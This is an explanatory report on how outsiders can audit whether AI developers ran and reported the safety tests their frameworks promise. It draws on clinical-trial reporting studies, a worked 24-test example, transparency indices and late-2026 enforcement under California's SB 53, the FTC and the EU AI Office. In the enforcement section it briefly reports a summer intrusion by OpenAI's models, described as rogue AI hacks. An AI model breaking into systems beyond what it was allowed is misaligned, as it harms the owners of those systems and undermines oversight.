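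When a system card doesn't mention a test, the chance that the developer skipped it depends on how often the developer reports the tests it runs. Suppose a developer releases 100 models, each with a system card, runs a certain test on 80 of them, and never claims a test it did not run. If it reports the test 95 per cent of the time it runs it, 24 cards will not mention the test. The developer ran the test in 4 of those cases and skipped it in 20, so a test missing from a card was probably not run. If it reports the test only 40 per cent of the time, 68 cards will not mention it, and the developer ran the test in 48 of those cases, or 71 per cent.

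An auditor will rarely know these rates, but a company's earlier cards give some indication. If five cards in a row reported a test and the sixth does not, the omission is more worrying than the absence of a test the company has never mentioned.

### A range for conduct

A document audit can directly measure whether a developer reported what it promised to report, but it can give only a range for how much of the promised work the developer did.

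Suppose a framework requires a developer to run 24 tests on a model and report every result in the system card. The card reports 18 results and omits 6, so the developer met 75 per cent of its reporting duties. If everything in the card is true, the developer ran at least 18 of the tests and perhaps all 24, so it met between 75 and 100 per cent of its testing duties.

The range is wider if some of the reports may be false. Let N be the number of duties, R the number of tests reported, A the number absent, and F the largest number of reported tests that the auditor thinks may not have taken place as described. Then

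lowest possible adherence = (R − F) ÷ N

highest possible adherence = (R + A) ÷ N.

If up to three of the 18 reports may be false, the range is 63 to 100 per cent. If any number of them may be false, the range is 0 to 100 per cent, and the audit provides no evidence about conduct.

Medical evidence on false reports is mixed. The protocol and the paper conflicted over the method of concealment in only four of Pildal's 102 trials. Hróbjartsson, Pildal and colleagues (2009), in *Reporting on blinding in trial protocols and corresponding publications was often inadequate*, likewise found few contradictions between 73 Danish protocols and the published articles. But agreement between a protocol and a paper does not prove that the investigators followed the protocol.

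*Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2009) reports the worst result. The team telephoned the researchers who wrote 2,235 papers that described a trial as randomised, and judged that only 207 of the trials (9 per cent) were. In another 115 cases, the researchers understood randomisation but claimed it falsely. In the remaining 1,913, they had misunderstood what it requires, so most of the false reports were probably sincere. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by reporting that it had measured how much a model helps novices when its test measured something else.

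Borrowing a rate from medicine barely narrows the range. Trial authors told Devereaux they had used concealment in 96 per cent of the cases where they hadn't reported it. If developers had likewise run 96 per cent of the tests their system cards omit, adherence in the invented case would be about 99 per cent. At Pildal's strict rate of 16 per cent, it would be about 79 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate for AI developers.

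The ranges are often too wide to show which of two companies did more. A rival that reported 21 of the same 24 tests would have a range of 88 to 100 per cent. It would have reported more tests than the first company, but it may have run only those 21 while the first company ran all 24.

### Whether silence should count as failure

Developers can object that it is unfair to penalize them for a missing paragraph when they may have done the work. Devereaux and colleagues conclude that readers should not assume a precaution was skipped because it was not reported, and the radiation group's trials show how unfair that assumption can be.

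A missing report doesn't prove that a test was skipped, so an auditor can't count six missing reports as six skipped tests. A reporting rate can still count them as missing, because the developer promised to report. If a company ran a test and published nothing about it, it broke that promise, however good the test was. The company also knows what happened and can usually explain it in a sentence, whereas an outsider may have no way to find out. The statistician Douglas Altman made the same point about trials in the BMJ, writing that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

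The objection holds when a framework requires the developer to test but not to publish the results. An auditor should then record the developer's conduct as unknown and leave the item out of the reporting rate. The documents can support a finding that a company did not report six tests it had promised to report, but not a finding that it skipped them.

### Asking the developer

The easiest way to narrow the range is to ask whoever holds the records. From the documents, Soares and colleagues could tell that 40 trials had analysed patients in their assigned groups. The known number rose to 48 when they checked their figures with the radiation group's statistical office, which held the records.

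Investigators' answers are less reliable without records to check them against. Most investigators who answered Chan's survey denied having unreported outcomes, even though their protocols revealed them. Pildal and colleagues cite a second survey in which 28 of 35 investigators did the same. Pildal and colleagues also suggest that how researchers contacted investigators and phrased their questions may explain some of the disagreement between the interview studies.

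Asking for the test's name, its date, the model version and a supporting document is therefore better than asking "Did you run it?" In the invented case, suppose the developer replies with a research paper that reports two of the six missing tests on the right version of the model. The developer has now accounted for 20 of the 24 tests, so the possible range for the share it ran narrows to 83 to 100 per cent. The reporting rate stays at 75 per cent because the developer had promised to put the results in the system card.

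### Outside confirmation of withheld details

A developer may have a good reason not to publish a result, but outsiders cannot tell whether a missing result was deliberately withheld or simply left out unless someone says so. The STREAM reporting standard lets an outside body, such as a government AI safety institute, vouch for withheld details. McCaslin and colleagues want the system card to confirm that the body received those specific details. A general remark that the company works with outside experts would not be enough.

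Reed and colleagues used the same rule when they scored three companies' cards. For details of how testers draw out a model's abilities, they suggest that the outside party also check whether the testers followed best practice and attest to that publicly. Such a statement is more useful than confirmation that a file exists. Ideally, it would give the test, the model version and the date, and specify whether the outside party saw the raw results or only the company's summary. Readers still have to trust the outside party's judgement, as they did with METR's reviews of Anthropic.

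Developers can often redact part of a result instead of all of it. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They hide the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but show that the answer contained four protocol steps totalling about 600 words. A reader can see what kind of task it was and how much is missing.

California's law, SB 53, also makes some gaps easier to interpret. As the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes, developers must describe and justify their redactions. Secrecy is therefore a less convincing explanation for an unmarked gap in a required report than it was before.

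If an outside institute confirms that it has seen the results of one more missing test, the developer has accounted for 21 tests, and the range becomes 88 to 100 per cent. If the framework had allowed such redactions, the reporting rate would also have risen.

### Requiring developers to state what they did not do

Most of the ambiguity would disappear if developers had to account for every promised test, including the ones they did not run. Parts of STREAM already require this. For example, when a language model grades the answers to a test, the card must state whether the developer checked the grades against those of human experts or another model. A developer that made no such check can still earn full credit by saying so and briefly explaining why.

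The same approach would work for a whole framework. The card could include a table that marks each promised test as reported here, reported elsewhere, withheld, not done, or not applicable, with a page reference or a reason for each entry. A developer could still lie, but under SB 53, falsely claiming to have done a test would carry more legal risk than saying nothing about it.

Admitting that a test was skipped lowers the top of the range. If the developer in the invented case says it skipped one of the three tests unaccounted for, it can have run at most 23, so the top of the range falls from 100 to 96 per cent while the bottom stays at 88. Because this looks worse, developers have a reason to stay silent unless disclosure is compulsory. Auditors can reduce that incentive by publishing the number of unexplained gaps beside the range, so that a company that admits skipping a test gets credit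 for having fewer unexplained gaps.

### Inspection by a regulator

Some questions need an inspector who can see the records. The US Food and Drug Administration sends officials to clinical trial sites for several days to check whether investigators followed the protocol and obtained consent. The officials may also compare the data sent to the sponsor with patients' hospital notes. About 2 per cent of the 644 site inspections in the 2013 fiscal year led to the most serious rating, which calls for regulatory action.

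Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious violations at one or more sites. In 22 of them, the agency had cited researchers for falsification or submitting false information. The 57 trials produced 78 articles, of which only 3 mentioned the problems. For 59 of the 78, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication. Because Seife started from trials with known violations, the study shows how rarely articles disclosed misconduct, but not how common misconduct is.

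In one trial of an anticoagulant, half of the 16 inspections led to the most serious rating, and the FDA judged the whole study unreliable. The article reporting the results mentioned none of this. The FDA had no systematic way to tell other scientists what it had found, and it redacted its documents so heavily that Seife could identify only 101 of the roughly 600 trials they mentioned.

Inspection of AI developers could have the same weakness. Kilpatrick Townsend notes that California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from its public records law. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required independent audits from 2030, but that requirement was dropped to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, come closer to what the FDA does, because the auditor will see unredacted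 material.

Regulators may also improve conduct before any inspection. In Wu's study, every trial of a drug awaiting approval was properly randomised, and the Chinese regulator had to approve the design of such trials in advance. Advance approval may not be the only reason, since the investigators in those trials may also have been better trained or better funded.

In the invented case, an inspector might confirm the tests reported in the card and find that the developer ran one of the last two missing tests but skipped the other. The developer would then have run 22 of the 24 tests, so its adherence to the duties to test would be 92 per cent. For outsiders to use that figure, the regulator would have to publish the finding for each duty, even if it kept the test results secret.

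## Whether measuring adherence changes what is reported

Watchdogs score system cards partly because they hope developers will report more next time. Medical journals have tried to improve trial reports since the CONSORT guideline appeared in 1996, and researchers have tested several of the journals' methods, some in randomised trials.

The methods require different amounts of work from authors and editors. A journal can endorse a guideline by telling authors that it supports the guideline, or request a checklist on which authors record where their paper covers each item. Checking means that somebody compares the paper itself with the guideline, and enforcing means that the journal corrects or rejects a paper that falls short.

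### Endorsing a guideline

Most of the evidence concerns endorsement. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 randomised trials, for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of the differences were statistically significant. Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99 per cent confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). For example, if 30 per cent of reports in other journals did so, 54 per cent in endorsing journals would.

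These comparisons cannot prove that endorsement caused the difference, because none of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment. A journal that endorses CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors. Some evaluations compared the same journals before and after endorsement, but trial reporting may have been improving everywhere. Four of the five authors also worked on CONSORT, though they acknowledged these weaknesses.

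Journals can also endorse a reporting guideline without requiring authors to use it. *Simple decision-tree tool to facilitate author identification of reporting guidelines during submission* cites a survey of 168 leading medical journals, in which 106 mentioned CONSORT in their instructions to authors and only 44 told authors they must use it. Turner and colleagues could not find out which journals checked whether authors had complied, so the effect of endorsement at the journals that did may be larger than their average.

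### Requesting a checklist

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of a request alone. The trial randomly assigned 1,689 papers on animal experiments submitted to PLOS ONE. For half, the journal told the authors to complete a checklist for ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for animal research, and to give the page that covered each item. If the authors sent nothing, the journal asked once more and then let the paper proceed without the checklist. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers.

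The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Pairs of trained readers then scored them without knowing which authors had received the request.

| What the paper reported | No request | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 ARRIVE items | 0% | 0% |
| Relevant items (median paper) | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| How the animals were kept | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether researchers assigned animals to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
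| How they chose the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Whether those assessing the results were blinded | 18.8% | 19.2% |

The main outcome, full compliance, was too demanding to reveal much, since a paper failed if it missed any one of 38 items. The results for single items are more informative. Only the item on how the animals were kept improved by more than chance could easily explain, and it covers details such as food and lighting, which authors can add to a finished paper in a sentence. The gain on random assignment may also be real, but the team did not test it for significance. The request added three days to the median time papers spent in the editorial office.

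A request had more effect at the Nature journals, which in 2013 began requiring life-science authors to complete a checklist during revision. According to *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), none of 203 animal studies from before the change reported all four of the most important safeguards against bias, compared with 31 of 181 from after it. In similar papers from other publishers, the numbers were 1 of 164 and 1 of 189. The study was not randomised, and about five in six of the later Nature papers still fell short. Authors revising a paper for a Nature journal are also close to being published there, which may make them take the checklist more seriously.

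Trials of writing aids have had mixed results. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, cite a randomised trial in which an online tool based on CONSORT moderately improved completeness. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested writing templates built from reporting guidelines and found no reliable evidence that they improved reporting.

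### Checking the paper itself

Journals already send papers to peer reviewers, so the easiest way to check reporting would be to ask them to do it. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials of this approach, with 421 published papers. Some reviewers received an email that listed the ten most important and poorly reported items and asked them to check each one. In the first trial, trial reports covered 69.3 per cent of the items adequately when reviewers had received the email and 66.6 per cent when they had not. In the second, on trial protocols, the figures were 46.1 and 45.6 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

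The results were better when one person was responsible for checking. In Blanco and colleagues' own trial, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well read trial reports submitted to BMJ Open. He checked eight core items, using the authors' own checklists to find the relevant passages, and wrote specific requests for whatever was missing. The editor sent these requests to the authors with the peer reviews. The team randomly assigned 24 papers, half to this check and half to the usual process. After revision, the checked papers adequately reported an average of 7.01 items, and the others 5.68. The difference was 1.43 items (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58) after adjusting for how complete the papers were at the start.

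The result depends partly on how the team treated six papers that the journal rejected before their authors could revise them. The team scored each one as eight minus its original score, so rejecting a badly reported paper counted as a success. Leaving the six out raises the difference to 1.75 items. The least favourable assumption about them lowers it to 0.03, but that assumption is implausible. Among revised papers, eight of the nine that were checked improved, six of them to the maximum score, while three of the nine unchecked papers improved slightly. The trial's small size and its reliance on one journal and one checker are larger reasons for doubt.

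The check took an average of 87 minutes per paper. At the same pace, checking 24 reporting commitments in a system card would take a little over four hours, which is manageable with only about a dozen developers. The editor's role would be harder to copy, because authors received the student's requests in a letter from a journal that had not yet accepted their paper, whereas a watchdog usually first sees a system card after the developer has released the model.

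### Pressure from outside

The COMPare project shows what can happen when outsiders ask an institution to enforce a standard it has endorsed. The five journals did not publish most of the project's letters, although the BMJ formally corrected one trial report. In most of the other responses that Goldacre and colleagues describe, the journals passed the responsibility to someone else. The New England Journal's editors wrote that any interested reader could compare an article with its protocol, a task that took COMPare's researchers up to seven hours. The Lancet left the trials' authors to reply and did not answer when the team asked for its own view. JAMA's editors said they already checked carefully for discrepancies, but authors in JAMA had disclosed only 39 per cent of the outcomes they had added.

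COMPare followed its letters for a year but did not measure whether the journals' later trial reports improved. It is therefore good evidence that public criticism may not get a report corrected, but weak evidence on whether criticism improves later reports.

Criticism from Parliament got a much stronger response. In January 2019, the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to more than fifty British universities and other public bodies, telling them to post the missing results of their drug trials on the European register by that summer. The letter also said that those that failed to comply would have to explain themselves at a hearing. A public website already tracked each sponsor's record. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average reporting rate at 20 major universities rose from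 29 per cent in October 2018 to 91 per cent in June 2021.

The average exaggerates the rise, because a university with one overdue trial counts as much as one with dozens. Across all the universities' trials combined, the rate rose from 51 to 93 per cent, which is still a large improvement. There was no control group, and campaigners and academics were pressing the universities at the same time. However, the letter did not cover trials on the American register, and by October 2020 British universities had posted results for only 10.2 per cent of their trials there. This makes it more likely that the letter caused the rise, though the universities also had no legal duty to report results for many of those trials.

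### Whether AI developers' scores have improved

Nobody has run an experiment like these on AI developers, and there are too few developers for a randomised trial to detect much. The next best evidence comes from indices that score the same companies repeatedly.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Many of the questions concern training data, computing power and how people use the models, so the index covers much more than safety. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025.

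The first rise is the best evidence that scoring AI developers can lead them to disclose more. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of relying only on what was already public, and each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. The later fall is harder to interpret because the 2025 edition had new questions and included xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. In 2023, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open models, argued that the index distorted transparency and that some questions suited companies selling a product better than groups like theirs.

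The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) measures safety practice more broadly. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. One area, information sharing, is closer to what a system card audit measures.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
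| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D− |

Of the eight companies in both editions, one got a higher overall grade and four got lower ones. This is weak evidence that their reporting got worse, because the grade also covers things like the harm their products have caused. The July edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, either of which could lower a company's grade even if it published more than before. Each expert also decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. The average also depends on which companies are graded. On the index's scale, where an A is worth 4, the nine companies average 1.27, but without Mistral they would average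 1.39.

Mistral, which came last, objects that the index penalises open models. It argues in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that its customers run the models themselves and can build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training), because that protection is much harder once anyone can download the model. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework and its test results. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both scored higher than Mistral.

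Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He added that more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, after little interest at first. That suggests they take the survey seriously, but Tegmark is not neutral, and a company can answer a survey without changing its system cards.

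In individual disputes, criticism has sometimes been followed by fuller reporting and sometimes not. After critics asked about the missing evaluations for Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google corrected its account and published safety reports about a week after the release. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card twice after the Midas Project complained about missing risk tiers, but neither revision added them.

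### Enforcement in late 2026

Three public authorities can now act on what developers report, and each can reach different conduct.

| Authority | What it can act on | Public action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Under SB 53, missing reports, misleading statements and failure to follow a framework | No known case under SB 53 |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, and demands for testimony |
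| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | No known fine |

California's law fits an adherence audit best, but the Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI in November was based on other grounds. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law also did not cover the intrusion by OpenAI's models that summer, an omission that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers a mistake. OpenAI had lobbied against the original bill, but in August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. The head of one smaller AI company told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from competitors that cannot afford to comply.

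The newest proposal goes well beyond reporting. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill around the start of December to set "speed limits" on AI development. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and the other contributors also expect SB 53 to need strengthening, including better ways for the state to verify what companies claim.

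The FTC has gone furthest in public. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry has not produced a public finding. The FTC does not need a state law or a safety framework to act, because its power over deceptive practices covers misleading statements that matter to consumers. Falsely claiming in a system card to have run a test might qualify. Leaving out a promised test would be a harder case, because the FTC would have to show that the omission misled people.

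In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is larger than under SB 53, at least for the biggest developers. But the public mostly cannot read the reports the AI Office receives, so the office could persuade a company to report much more without any change in the company's system cards.

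It is too early to tell whether any of this has improved reporting. SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months, and developers had other reasons to change their cards in that time, including much more capable models and several serious incidents. The British universities responded to a threat that named the missing results and set a deadline. They did so before any hearing took place, which suggests that a credible threat can be enough.

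### Filling in boxes and promising less

Scoring can also make reports look better without making them more informative. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually …*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) examined 12 trials from journals that publish authors' completed checklists. Six research teams had used the wrong version of the checklist. Of the other six, only one had a checklist that fully matched its paper. One team claimed to have explained how it concealed the allocation of treatments, but its paper described only picking a card "blindly". Twelve papers are too few to estimate how common such mismatches are, but these had survived peer review, and Blanco and colleagues suspected that a completed checklist falsely reassures editors.

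AI developers could fill in a table of promised tests just as carelessly. The table would still help if each entry gave a page number and somebody checked that page. SB 53's penalty for misleading statements also gives developers a reason to be careful that medical researchers mostly lack.

Companies can also raise their score on an index by cooperating with its publisher. Two of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators are whether a company engages with the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could improve on both without publishing anything about its models. The British universities put most of their effort into what Parliament was measuring. Their results appeared on the European register, but their written policies on reporting trials improved only from 2.8 to 4.6 points out of 7. Six of the 20 policies still did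 not reflect the duty to post drug trial results on the register.

There is weaker evidence that scoring leads developers to promise less. Zhu's study found that developers have weakened their frameworks, and Anthropic wrote a thinner framework for SB 53 than its voluntary one. The Anthropic example suggests that legal liability encourages caution, but none of the company's stated reasons for rewriting its voluntary policy involved an outside score. Nobody has published regular adherence scores for long enough to test whether developers promise less in response.

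Scoring a framework's content could discourage developers from weakening their commitments, but only if readers notice the change. The Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to reverse the retreat from its commitment to pause, yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and it still had the highest grade for safety frameworks. Losing one commitment can have little visible effect on an average of 37 indicators, so an index meant to deter such changes should list them beside the grade.

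Trial registries require medical researchers to name the outcomes they will measure, so researchers can't avoid commitments as easily as AI developers can. SB 53 lets developers decide how much to commit to. A legal minimum for reporting, such as the result of every dangerous-capability test run before release, would limit how much a developer could raise its adherence score by deleting promises from its framework.
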